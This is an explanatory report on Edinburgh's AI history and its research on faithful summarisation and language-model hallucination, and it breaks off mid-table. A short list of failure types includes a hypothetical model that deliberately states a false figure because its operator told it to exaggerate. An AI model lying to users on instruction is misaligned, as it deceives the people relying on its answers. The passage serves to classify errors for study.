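# Trustworthy Language Models and Autonomous Systems: Research at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics

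## The School of Informatics, its AI tradition and its present groups

The University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics teaches and researches computer science, artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science. It has about 370 academic staff and 1,700 students. The university created it in 1998 by merging three departments, but AI research in the city goes back to 1963, when Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who had known Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, started a small group there. The university claims in *Our AI legacy* that Edinburgh is the birthplace of AI in Europe. In *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, Williams, Galanos and Yang make the smaller, more easily checked claim that Edinburgh was one of the few places in the world working on AI in the mid-1960s, along with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

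A good part of the School's recent research is about when readers can believe the text and explanations that a language model produces, and when people can rely on a self-driving vehicle, a robot or a team of learning programs.

### Michie, Meltzer and Freddy

Michie was Reader in Surgical Science when he set up his group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. According to *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007), a first-hand history by a later head of the AI department, he had left Bletchley believing that people could build machines that think and learn. In 1966 the university gave him a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, and he persuaded two Cambridge scientists to join it: the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins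 wanted computer models that would explain the human mind.

Bernard Meltzer, who had come to logic from electrical engineering, meanwhile set up a separate Metamathematics Unit to study automated reasoning, in which programs derive conclusions from premises. In 1970 he became the founding editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

Michie's side produced Freddy, a famous series of robots. Freddy II had a heavy arm and cameras hanging from an overhead frame, with a moving table underneath. Given a jumbled heap of wooden parts, the robot found the pieces by sight and built a toy car and a toy boat in about 16 hours. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* attributes the slowness to the limited computing power available for controlling movement. The main computer started out with less than 200 kilobytes of memory.

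Freddy's programmers had to specify each job as a list of gripper positions, which was tedious and produced a program that worked only for that job. So three of them wrote RAPT, a language in which the programmer states how the parts should relate (this face against that one, these edges parallel) and the computer works out the positions. In the mid-1980s the group also tried to make RAPT reason about uncertainty, such as parts slightly the wrong size or arms that stop slightly short. The attempt failed because the number of cases grew too large for any computer to work through.

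### The Lighthill report

In 1973 the Science Research Council, the public body that had paid for much of Michie's department, published a survey of AI by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. Two accounts give different reasons why the council wanted the survey, and both can be true. Howe says the council had heard about quarrels between the department's senior members. He led one of the research groups at the time, so he was well informed but not entirely neutral. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), which draws on the Royal Society's archives, points to worries about a lack of results and the price of American computers. It adds that Lighthill had received fairly strong guidance about what to find.

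The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) opens with Lighthill's survey of AI and also prints replies from Michie and Longuet-Higgins. Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at specific jobs. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, the bridge between them, was building robots that imitate human abilities in toy worlds. He found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C but very little in B, and without B he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

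His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. A general-purpose reasoner has to consider combinations of the items it knows, and their number grows so quickly as items are added that faster computers barely help. He argued that the programs that did work succeeded because people had built detailed knowledge of one narrow problem into them.

Lighthill said he had spent two months on the subject. His diagnosis has held up better than his forecasts, one of which was that machine reading of handwriting looked completely out of reach. But his verdict mattered more than either. Michie wrote an impassioned defence. Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill, coined the term "cognitive science" for the work he thought worth doing, and left for Sussex in 1974. The university then put what remained into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Meltzer, with a separate unit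 for Michie. Williams and colleagues record that by 1979 the department was down to four academic staff.

### Logic programming and machine-checked proof

Of Edinburgh's AI traditions, logic fared best in the lean years, and it may have spread most widely. In 1971 Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner, members of Meltzer's circle, published a method for finding proofs in first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "not" and "if". Alain Colmerauer in Marseille, who wanted a computer to converse in French, read about the method and invited Kowalski to visit. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how the two men found that if a programmer writes logical statements in a certain style, the search for a proof behaves like a running program.

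For example, suppose the statements include a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Anna's grandchildren, the system tries to prove that she has one. It looks for a Y among her children, then for a Z among Y's children. If it finds no Z, it goes back and tries another Y. The Z that completes the proof is the answer. The programmer defines the relationship without writing a procedure to search for it.

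Colmerauer's group turned this into the language Prolog in 1972. Two years later David H. D. Warren carried it to Edinburgh as a large deck of punched cards, where he wrote the first compiler that translated Prolog into machine code. This made it about as fast as Lisp, the established AI language. He did this work on a DEC-10, the American model that Edinburgh had been pressing the research council to buy when the council called in Lighthill. Edinburgh Prolog later influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computing project of the 1980s. Britain responded to the Japanese project with its own funding programme, Alvey, which paid for the Edinburgh department to grow from 4 academic staff to 15.

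The other export was machine-checked proof. Around 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner wrote a proof checker. The experience left him wanting a compromise between fully automatic proof, which looked impossibly difficult, and checking a proof one step at a time, which looked impossibly tedious, according to *Isabelle*, an early paper on one of the successor systems. In about 1977 his group produced Edinburgh LCF, a proof checker that users could program.

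If users can add their own code, a bug in it could let the system "prove" something false. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) describes how Milner prevented this by making *theorem* a protected type of data. A small core of the program, the kernel, contains the rules of inference, and only those rules can produce an object of that type. Code outside the kernel can search for a proof by any method, but if it goes wrong, it produces no theorem. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel.

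Most modern proof assistants contain such a kernel. Engineers have used Isabelle, a descendant of LCF, to verify an entire operating-system kernel. The design reduces what people have to trust but does not remove the need for trust, and *Isabelle* notes that LCF users found a serious bug every year or so. Paulson and colleagues trace today's interactive provers to two systems of the 1970s, LCF and the theorem prover of Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had also worked in Meltzer's group.

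Edinburgh's early language research was smaller in scale, but two of its programs seem close to current research. Anthony Davey's program played noughts and crosses against its operator and then wrote a commentary on the game, describing moves by their strategic purpose instead of just listing squares. Williams and colleagues see it as a forerunner of explainable AI. Richard Power's program had two simulated robots talk to each other until they agreed on a plan for a shared goal. Power used two robots because a human partner tends to take control of the conversation.

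### From the Applications Institute to the School

By the early 1980s British companies were asking the department for more technical help than its few staff could give. In July 1983 Howe responded by launching the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute (AIAI), a non-profit body that taught clients to build and use AI systems. *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, by Williams, and the university's own list of its AI units both give the date as 1984, but Howe's date of 1983 is probably right because he launched the institute himself. After ten years AIAI had about twenty technical staff and a turnover of just under £1 million.

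In 1998 the university merged the departments of Artificial Intelligence, Cognitive Science and Computer Science, along with AIAI and a research centre on human communication. The merger brought together work on robots, logic and models of the mind, whose advocates had fallen out badly thirty years earlier. The researchers moved into a shared building, the Informatics Forum, in 2008. The School now has six research institutes. Language researchers work in the Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation, and roboticists in the Institute of Perception, Action and Behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence and its Applications Institute, which took that name in 2019, keeps the initials AIAI. The other three institutes cover machine learning and neural computation, computer architecture, and the theory of computation.

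### Language models and agents

The School's current work depends on two kinds of system that a newcomer needs to know.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability it gives to a whole passage is therefore a product:

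$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token in position $t$. The program that does this is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers (billions, in most current models). Training sets the weights. The training software shows the network some text, compares its prediction with the token that really came next, and shifts every weight slightly so that the real token would have been more probable. Developers usually follow this with further rounds based on human ratings or automatic checks.

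The weights normally stay fixed once people are using the model. The activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network computes from the input on the way to a prediction, change from one question to the next. The weights are roughly like the wiring of a circuit, and the activations are like the currents that flow when someone plugs something in. Several Edinburgh methods read or alter activations without changing the weights.

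The basic training step checks whether a sentence resembles what people write, not whether it is true. This causes much of the difficulty in trusting a language model's output. Later rounds of training help but don't guarantee that the output is true.

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A reward is a numerical score for how well things went, and reinforcement learning is any method that adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time.

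Michie built a very early example in 1961, out of about 300 matchboxes, because he had no access to a digital computer. His machine, MENACE, played noughts and crosses. Each box stood for one position in the game and held coloured beads, one colour per possible move. To make a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the right box, so the chance of move $a$ in position $s$ was

$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{\text{beads of colour } a \text{ in box } s}{\text{all beads in box } s}$$

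When MENACE had four red beads, two blue beads and two green beads to choose from, it played the red move half the time. The operator added beads of the colours just played after a good result and removed some after a defeat. The bead counts were the policy, and the result of the game was the reward. Over hundreds of games, bad moves became rare and the machine played well.

A car in traffic can meet far too many situations to give each one its own matchbox, so modern agents use a neural network instead. The two kinds of system also overlap. Developers use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models, and a language model that can run software or browse the web is an agent.

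### Trustworthiness and alignment

A system is trustworthy if people can rely on its outputs or actions for a stated use and have evidence that they can. Lighthill's survey includes an example that he used to embarrass AI researchers. Smith's Aviation had built an automatic landing system for large aircraft using classical control engineering. The Air Registration Board certified the system after receiving the convincing evidence it had demanded of a failure rate below one in ten million. That evidence established trustworthiness only for landing aircraft, not for any other job the same equipment might do.

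Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is highly capable and hard to check. Freddy provides a small example of the problem. According to National Museums Scotland, which has Freddy II on display, the team taught the robot to put scattered pieces into a box, and it then tried to tidy away the box as well. The team meant it to tidy only the pieces, but the task as they taught it did not exclude the box. The mistake was harmless because the robot was slow, sat on a frame in a laboratory, and had people watching it. Alignment researchers worry about similar mistakes in systems that have none of these safeguards.

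### Who works on what

These are the researchers whose names come up most in the Edinburgh work on trust.

| Researcher | Field |
|---|---|
| Mirella Lapata | Summarisation and text generation |
| Ivan Titov | Language understanding; how models reach their outputs |
| Shay Cohen | Natural language processing, including explanations in words |
| Pasquale Minervini | Hallucination and conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt |
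| Edoardo Ponti | Efficient, modular and multilingual language models |
| Laura Perez-Beltrachini | Generating text from documents and data |
| Antonio Vergari | Machine learning with probabilities and logical constraints |
| Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Robot learning and safe autonomy |
| Sethu Vijayakumar | Robot control and shared control between people and machines |
| Helen Hastie | Interaction between people and robots |
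| Stefano Albrecht | Learning and planning among several agents |

Hastie is also Head of School as of October 2026. Albrecht founded the Autonomous Agents Research Group, which has produced most of the School's work on predicting other drivers and cooperating with unfamiliar partners. Researchers in these fields often move to companies or also hold company posts, so the table shows lines of work and may not match the current staff.

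The School's older AI traditions are easy to find in its present work. Language and robotics have their own groups. Work on logic continues in Vergari's constraints and in the driving researchers' preference for models small enough to verify formally. Work on planning continues in IGP2, a system that chooses a car's manoeuvres by reasoning about where the other drivers are trying to go. Researchers have mostly stopped writing the knowledge in by hand. Today's systems learn most of it from data, which avoids the labour that Lighthill complained of but leaves people much less sure what a system has learned.

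One project combines several of these habits. Albrecht, Cohen and the cognitive scientist Chris Lucas led it, with Cheng Wang as postdoctoral researcher. They aimed to let passengers ask a self-driving car in ordinary English why it did what it did, and the answer was to come from the car's own planning process (University of Edinburgh, 2024). The project description dates from November 2024, so it is evidence only of where the four worked then.

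The project belongs to the Edinburgh Laboratory for Integrated AI (ELIAI), which supports research combining branches of AI that are usually studied separately. Williams has been its director. Centres for doctoral training, which fund and teach cohorts of PhD students, are another large source of support. Edinburgh has one in robotics, shared with Heriot-Watt University, and a newer one in responsible natural language processing. Grants from the UK's AI Security Institute and from ARIA, a government agency for high-risk research, are more recent.

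### What counts as Edinburgh work

A paper counts as Edinburgh work if at least one of its authors was at the School when the research was done. This rule is generous, and many of the papers it includes have co-authors at firms or other universities. If we apply the rule to the School's predecessors, Kowalski and Kuehner's proof method is Edinburgh work, but the first Prolog system is not, because Colmerauer's group wrote it in Marseille. Warren's 1977 paper on the compiled version of Prolog also qualifies, although *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* places both of his co-authors at a laboratory in Lisbon and credits them with major contributions to the full system. For recent papers too, an Edinburgh author shows that the School took part, but not who had the idea or who paid for the computers.

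## Faithful summaries: text that says only what its source says

Summarisation is the easiest place to start checking a language model's text because the checker has the source document. Errors in open-ended answers are harder to detect because those answers usually come without a source. A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, and factual if its claims are true, whether or not the source supports them.

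Faithfulness is different from factual accuracy. If a newspaper misreports a death toll, a faithful summary repeats the mistake. There is more disagreement about summaries that add true information missing from the source. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for Mayor of London. The journalist's own one-sentence summary gave the year of the election as 2016, which appears nowhere in the article. The year is correct and useful to a reader, but adding it makes the summary unfaithful.

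Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss this example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They note that researchers disagree about whether to allow such additions, and they would allow true ones that improve the summary, since good writers draw on what they already know. But someone who asks for a summary of a witness statement wants to know what the witness said, and even a true addition would mislead them about that.

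### Distortions and additions

Maynez and colleagues call any unsupported part of a summary a hallucination, and they distinguish two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, while an extrinsic one adds material the source doesn't contain. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source don't count as hallucinations.

Here is an invented article:

> The ferry *Isla* ran aground off Oban on Tuesday evening. A lifeboat took all 40 passengers ashore. The captain stayed aboard until a tug arrived.

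And here are three summaries of it:

- A lifeboat took 40 passengers ashore after a ferry ran aground off Oban.
- A tug took 40 passengers ashore after a ferry ran aground off Oban.
- A lifeboat took 40 passengers ashore after a ferry ran aground in fog off Oban.

Saying that the tug carried the passengers is an intrinsic error, because the article mentions a tug but it didn't carry them. Adding the fog is an extrinsic error, because nothing in the article supports it. The sentence may still be factual, since Tuesday may well have been foggy. The summary that mentions neither the tug nor the fog is faithful.

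### XSum

In 2018, a program could do well on most collections of news summaries by copying the first few sentences of each article. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), all at Edinburgh, wanted a task where copying would fail. Many BBC web stories open with an introductory sentence that is labelled in the page's code and usually written by the article's author. They collected 226,711 archived stories from 2010 to 2017, removed that sentence from each, and used it as the summary of the remaining text. They called the dataset XSum, for "extreme summarisation".

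The average article has 431 words and the average summary has 23. About 36% of the words in the summaries and 83% of the two-word sequences don't appear in the articles. In a similar dataset built from CNN stories, 17% of the summary words are missing from the articles. The dataset's three creators intended that copying text from the articles would not work as a way to summarize them, and it doesn't.

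However, the journalist wrote that sentence as the start of the story, not as a summary of it, and the rest of the article often doesn't repeat its facts. Without its first line, the Goldsmith article begins with an unnamed MP saying he was "honoured". His name appears later, but many details don't. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that 55% of XSum examples contain a date, number or other quantity, but that fewer than 16% of the test summaries contain one that also appears in the article. Training on XSum therefore rewards a model for producing details that aren't in the article, which in effect teaches it to guess.

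### The Google study

Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happens. All four authors worked at Google Research, but they studied XSum, an Edinburgh dataset that one of them, Shashi Narayan, had helped to build. Narayan had moved to Google by the time the journal version of the XSum paper appeared, as *What is this Article about?* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2019).

The team took 500 test articles and five one-sentence summaries of each. Four came from neural networks, including T-ConvS2S, which Edinburgh researchers had published with the dataset, and the fifth was the BBC's own. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked the same word. Three annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to decide whether each of the 1,869 hallucinated system summaries was true.

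| Writer of the summary | Distorts the article | Adds to the article | Does either | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| T-ConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

The BBC row is surprising because a system that imitated the journalists perfectly would write an unfaithful summary about three times in four. The team presumed that the journalists' additions were true and didn't check them. The systems had learned to add information too, but without the journalists' knowledge, and when the team checked their additions, roughly nine in ten or more failed. BertS2S did best. It was the only one of the four trained on a large body of other text before XSum, which probably gave it more facts to draw on.

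XSum's design can explain the additions more easily than the distortions, which the systems made at least twice as often as the journalists did.

Maynez and colleagues also argued that if single-sentence summaries go wrong this often, longer ones must have the problem too. They were right that the problem exists elsewhere, but the XSum rates don't apply there. Zhao and colleagues cite two earlier studies of other summarisation systems, which found factual errors in 25% to 30% of summaries.

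### Why word overlap misses these errors

The standard automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. For single words,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the summary}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

and the usual headline figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

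Suppose the faithful ferry sentence is the reference. A summary that changes 40 passengers to 400 is wrong, but it keeps 12 of the 13 words and scores 92%. "All the passengers on the stranded ferry are back on land" is faithful but scores 17%, because it shares only two words with the reference.

The same thing happens with real summaries. For the Goldsmith article, PtGen wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", followed by nonsense. The party, the first name and the result are all wrong. The summary still scored 45.7, higher than the 38.4 average of the best system in the study.

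ROUGE also compares the summary only with the reference, not with the article. On XSum the reference is usually unfaithful, so a system can gain points by guessing what the journalist added. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling, has the same weakness. Maynez and colleagues measured how well each metric tracked their annotators' judgements of faithfulness, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. ROUGE scored at most 0.20 and BERTScore 0.19.

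### Entailment and question answering

It is better to test the summary against the source. An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates whether one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. A good classifier would find that the ferry article contradicts the tug summary and neither implies nor contradicts the mention of fog.

Entailment scores correlated best with the annotators' judgments, but only moderately, at 0.43. The classifier had been trained on pairs of single sentences but was applied here to whole articles. It labelled 20% of the BBC sentences as contradictions, although the annotators found distortions in only 7.4% of them, which suggests many false alarms.

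Maynez and colleagues also point out that the score is easy to game. An article always entails its own first sentence, so a program that copies that sentence gets a perfect score for a useless summary. The score was still somewhat useful. When they used it to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone, though ROUGE fell by about 2.5 points.

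Question answering checks a summary less directly. One program writes questions that the summary answers, and another tries to answer them from the article. The summary passes if the answers match. The results had a correlation of 0.04 with the annotators' judgments, which is almost no relation.

But a question can miss the error. "How many passengers went ashore?" has the same answer, 40, in both the fog summary and the article. One system in the study wrote that a coal mine had collapsed because of "the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the summary passed because the answer in the article was also "coal". A question can also contain a false claim, and the answering program may still find the expected answer. Maynez and colleagues expected better question writing to fix some of these problems.

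### Wrong numbers

Zhao and colleagues, all at Edinburgh, focused on incorrect quantities because a reader is unlikely to notice one unless it is wildly off. In one of their examples, an article covers a new volcanic eruption and also mentions one in 2014 that killed more than a dozen people. The summary says at least 11 people died in the new eruption.

Their system, HERMAN, learned from examples of right and wrong quantities, which they generated automatically. They labelled BBC summaries "verified", then made "unverified" versions by replacing the quantities with others of the same type from the same article, such as one date with another. HERMAN learned to label each quantity and to score the summary as a whole. It distinguished verified summaries from unverified ones about 80% of the time.

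Summarisation programs usually keep several candidate sentences as they write and output the most probable. HERMAN rescored the candidates and ranked the one with the best-supported quantities first. For BART, the strongest of the three summarisers tested, ROUGE precision rose from 41.5 to 43.5, recall fell from 49.6 to 47.9, and F1 barely changed, from 44.6 to 44.8. Picking the shortest candidate raised F1 further, to 45.4, but partly by leaving quantities out.

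ROUGE is a poor measure of faithfulness, so the human test matters more, but it was very small. Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original in 7. If both choices were equally likely to win, HERMAN's would win at least 12 of the 19 about 18% of the time. The paper reasonably calls the result preliminary.

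The bigger problem is in the training data. The "verified" label assumes that the article supports the BBC's quantities, but Zhao and colleagues' own count shows that it often doesn't. The swapped-in quantities always came from the article, so at worst a network could lower its training error by rejecting numbers that appear there.

One of the test pairs also shows that a summary can be wrong even if its number appears in the source. A British insurance tax was going up from 6% to 9.5%. Both summaries got the size of the rise wrong, but the volunteers preferred the one with a rise "by 9.5%" to the one with a rise "by 9%".

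### Long documents and citations

Checking methods have since moved towards smaller units. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a paper on summarising several documents with citations, describes a progression from word overlap to entailment, question answering and then atomic claims, which are statements of a single fact. The faithful ferry summary contains at least three: a ferry ran aground off Oban, a lifeboat took passengers ashore, and there were 40 of them. A checker can assess each one separately. Atomic claims also help with citations, because a program can merge matching claims from several documents and cite all of those documents.

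Edinburgh's recent work has moved to much longer sources. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, worked with novels and American court files of more than 100,000 tokens. The usual method is to have a model summarise the text in chunks, then merge the summaries in stages until one remains. Each merge uses only the earlier summaries, so it cannot correct errors the model introduced in them and may make those errors worse.

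To remedy this, Ou and Lapata carried passages of the original text up through the merges. They tried three ways to choose the passages: a program trained to pick out key sentences, a search that used the chunk's summary as the query, and the model's own citations. They then either placed the passages alongside the summaries or replaced the summaries with them.

Placing key sentences beside the summaries worked best overall. With a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1, this raised the score for summaries of novels from 42.2 to 45.6, on a measure that matches claims with an expert's plot summary. Using citations to choose passages worked least well. Ou and Lapata found that the models had trouble citing accurately, which is a reason to be cautious about any summary with references after each sentence.

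The automatic scores disagreed sharply. Replacing summaries with cited passages gave the highest AlignScore, 78.4 compared with 57.8 for ordinary merging. AlignScore tests a summary against the source much as entailment does. The same variant came last on the claim-matching score, at 21.8. Ou and Lapata found that summaries from the replacement methods were full of casual dialogue and scene-setting and left out major events. This is a milder form of the gaming that Maynez and colleagues had warned about, because text that stays close to a few passages is easy to support whether or not it covers the plot.

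The researchers checked each claim about one novel by hand. With key sentences alongside the summaries, 72.7% of claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging and 48.8% with key sentences in place of the summaries. One book is thin evidence, but annotation is expensive, at $200 to $250 per book by an earlier estimate they cite. Even the best method got more than a quarter of its claims wrong, mostly by contradicting the novel.

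### What current models still get wrong

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five models much newer than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the paper's six authors, Zheng Zhao, is at Edinburgh. The models were tested on hard material, which consisted of long Chinese fiction, groups of news stories, research papers rewritten for the public, recorded talks, and EU law in 24 languages.

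Crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. The published human summaries may have been in the models' training data, so the team paid people to write 120 new ones. With these, the human lead on faithfulness grew. The lead also grew with the length of the source, from 0.26 points for the shortest third of the research papers to 0.57 for the longest third.

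The team also had the models grade one another's summaries, leaving out each model's marks for its own work, and the models too gave the human summaries higher marks. This result doesn't depend on crowd workers, who may struggle to check a summary closely against a very long piece of fiction.

The automatic checks again raised the question of how to treat true statements that aren't in the source. The team split every summary into atomic claims and compared them with the source alone. Human summaries scored higher than the models' on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, made up of research papers, 69% of the claims in human summaries passed, compared with 72% to 75% for the models, because people explaining science to the public add background that isn't in the paper. When the team let the checkers search the web as well, the human summaries' scores recovered. Such additions are probably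 part of the reason some earlier studies that checked only against the source concluded that people hallucinate more than models do.

When given only the source as evidence, the checkers rejected between a fifth and just over a quarter of the models' claims. Some of those rejections must be mistakes, since the checkers also rejected 15% to 20% of the human claims on the four datasets where people did better than the models. Asking a model to review and correct its draft only slightly narrowed the human lead on faithfulness.

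Liu and colleagues describe the remaining errors as subtle: changed quantities, causes swapped with effects, and events in the wrong order. They don't count how often each occurs. Existing checkers are fairly good at catching a wrong name or a missing "not", but much worse at catching these errors. For example, "A ferry ran aground off Oban after a lifeboat took 40 passengers ashore" reverses the order of events but uses the same 13 words as the faithful summary.

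## Hallucination in general-purpose language models: measuring, detecting and reducing it

People often ask a language model a question without giving it a source document that the answer should be faithful to. A checker can then either look the answer up or look for warning signs in the model, such as different answers to the same question or low probabilities for the words in its answer. Looking for warning signs takes fewer resources, but it can miss false answers that the model gives consistently and with high probability.

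A bad answer can also have several causes. Suppose someone asks how many years passed between Michie's first AI group in Edinburgh and the creation of the School. The right answer is 35, from 1963 to 1998. A model could fail to give it in at least four ways:

- It answers that it doesn't know. This is ignorance, which is unhelpful but not false.
- It answers 40 years, because Michie started his group in 1958. This is a hallucination, since the date is made up.
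- It gives both dates correctly and then answers 25 years. This is a slip in reasoning.
- It gives the right answer in other conversations but says 50 years here, because its operator told it to exaggerate. This is a deliberate falsehood.

Most benchmarks mark the last three alike as wrong, although they need different remedies. A search engine could supply the missing date, but it wouldn't fix the subtraction or stop the lie.

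### Translations unrelated to the original

Some of Edinburgh's earlier work on hallucination was about machine translation, where there is a source text but the output sometimes has little to do with it. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on medical text and tested it on subtitles, law, computing and the Koran. The system translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", and a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning that would fit a medicine leaflet.

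They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated in content to the German. They proposed exposure bias as the cause. During normal training, the system predicts each word of a translation from the correct earlier words. In use, it has only its own earlier words, which may be wrong. It hasn't been trained to recover from such errors, so it may rely too much on its own output and too little on the German.

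To test this, they gave the system further training with a method that avoids exposure bias, Minimum Risk Training. The system writes whole translations of its own, and training reduces their expected error:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\tilde y}P(\tilde y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y)$$

Here $x$ is the German sentence, $y$ the human translation, $\tilde y$ a translation by the system, $\theta$ the system's weights, and $\Delta$ a measure of how far $\tilde y$ is from $y$. Four sampled translations per sentence were used in place of all possible ones.

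With standard training, 33% to 35% of translations outside the medical domain were hallucinations, compared with 1% to 2% inside it. Minimum Risk Training reduced the rate outside the medical domain to between 26% and 29%. It barely changed translation quality on medical text, so a developer who tested only on that text would have seen no reason to use it.

Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the system gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On text outside its domain, the standard system gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the system was unlikely to recover if it got the first words wrong. Minimum Risk Training widened the gap between the correct translations and the random sentences.

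This supports their explanation, but most of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can be only part of the cause. The new training method also scored whole translations instead of single words, which may explain some of the improvement.

### The Hallucinations Leaderboard

Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, compared 20 open models on 15 tasks, six for factuality and nine for faithfulness.

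The factuality tasks include trivia questions, questions about obscure people and things, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. In others, the model has to judge whether a claim is true. The faithfulness tasks include summarising news, answering questions about a passage, and following instructions. Another, NQ-Swap, replaces the right answer in a document with another name, and a faithful model should give the replacement.

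The table shows how models' average scores on each group of tasks changed with instruction tuning (further training on instructions and suitable responses) and model size. "7B" means seven billion weights.

| Comparison | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction tuning** | | |
| Llama 2 7B to its Chat version | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B to Vicuna | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B to its Chat version | +2.6 | +0.1 |
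| Mistral 7B to its Instruct version | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B to OpenHermes | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B to its Instruct version | +0.8 | −2.8 |
| **Size** | | |
| GPT-Neo, 125M to 2.7B | +2.2 | +4.9 |
| Bloom, 560M to 7.1B | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 13B | +1.8 | +4.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B to 13B | +3.6 | +2.1 |

Instruction tuning improved faithfulness in five of the seven comparisons and factuality in four. That difference seems too small to support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that tuning improves faithfulness but does not reliably improve factuality. The evidence on model size is stronger, since both scores rose with size in every family. Factuality rose more than faithfulness in three of the four size comparisons, probably because a larger network can store more facts. However, the smallest GPT-Neo model followed instructions more accurately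 than the larger ones, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the larger models' stronger tendency to rely on memorised text.

The scores average several kinds of accuracy, so they are not hallucination rates. For summaries, they use a version of ROUGE, which tracks faithfulness poorly. A model that ignores an instruction to write more than 400 words loses faithfulness points even if it invents nothing.

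Hong and colleagues also found that models were better at judging statements than at producing true ones. Some of that gap may come from the test format, because a guess is right about half the time on a true-or-false question but almost never on an open question.

### Contrastive decoding and DeCoRe

One way to reduce hallucination without changing a model's weights is to change how it chooses its next token. Contrastive decoding favours tokens that are more probable in a good prediction than in a worse one. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Edinburgh and the drug company AstraZeneca, gets the worse prediction by disabling part of the same model.

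Most current language models contain attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is working on. Other researchers had found that certain heads, which they named retrieval heads, do much of the copying from the prompt. DeCoRe makes use of them as follows:

1. Hide a sentence in a long text, ask the model about it, and record how often each head copies the right tokens.
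2. Make a second version of the model in which the best copiers output zero. In one example, Gema and colleagues disabled ten heads.
3. Run both versions at every token and combine their predictions:

$$p(x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{full}}(x)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{masked}}(x)^{\alpha}}$$

4. Set $\alpha$ to the entropy of the full model's prediction, $-\sum_x p_{\text{full}}(x)\log p_{\text{full}}(x)$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out, so the contrast is strongest when the model is least certain.

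For example, suppose a document says a ferry ran aground off Oban, and the user asks where it happened. For simplicity, assume there are only three possible next tokens. With these invented probabilities, the entropy is 1.01, so $\alpha$ is about 1.

| Next token | Full model | Masked model | Full² ÷ masked | New probability |
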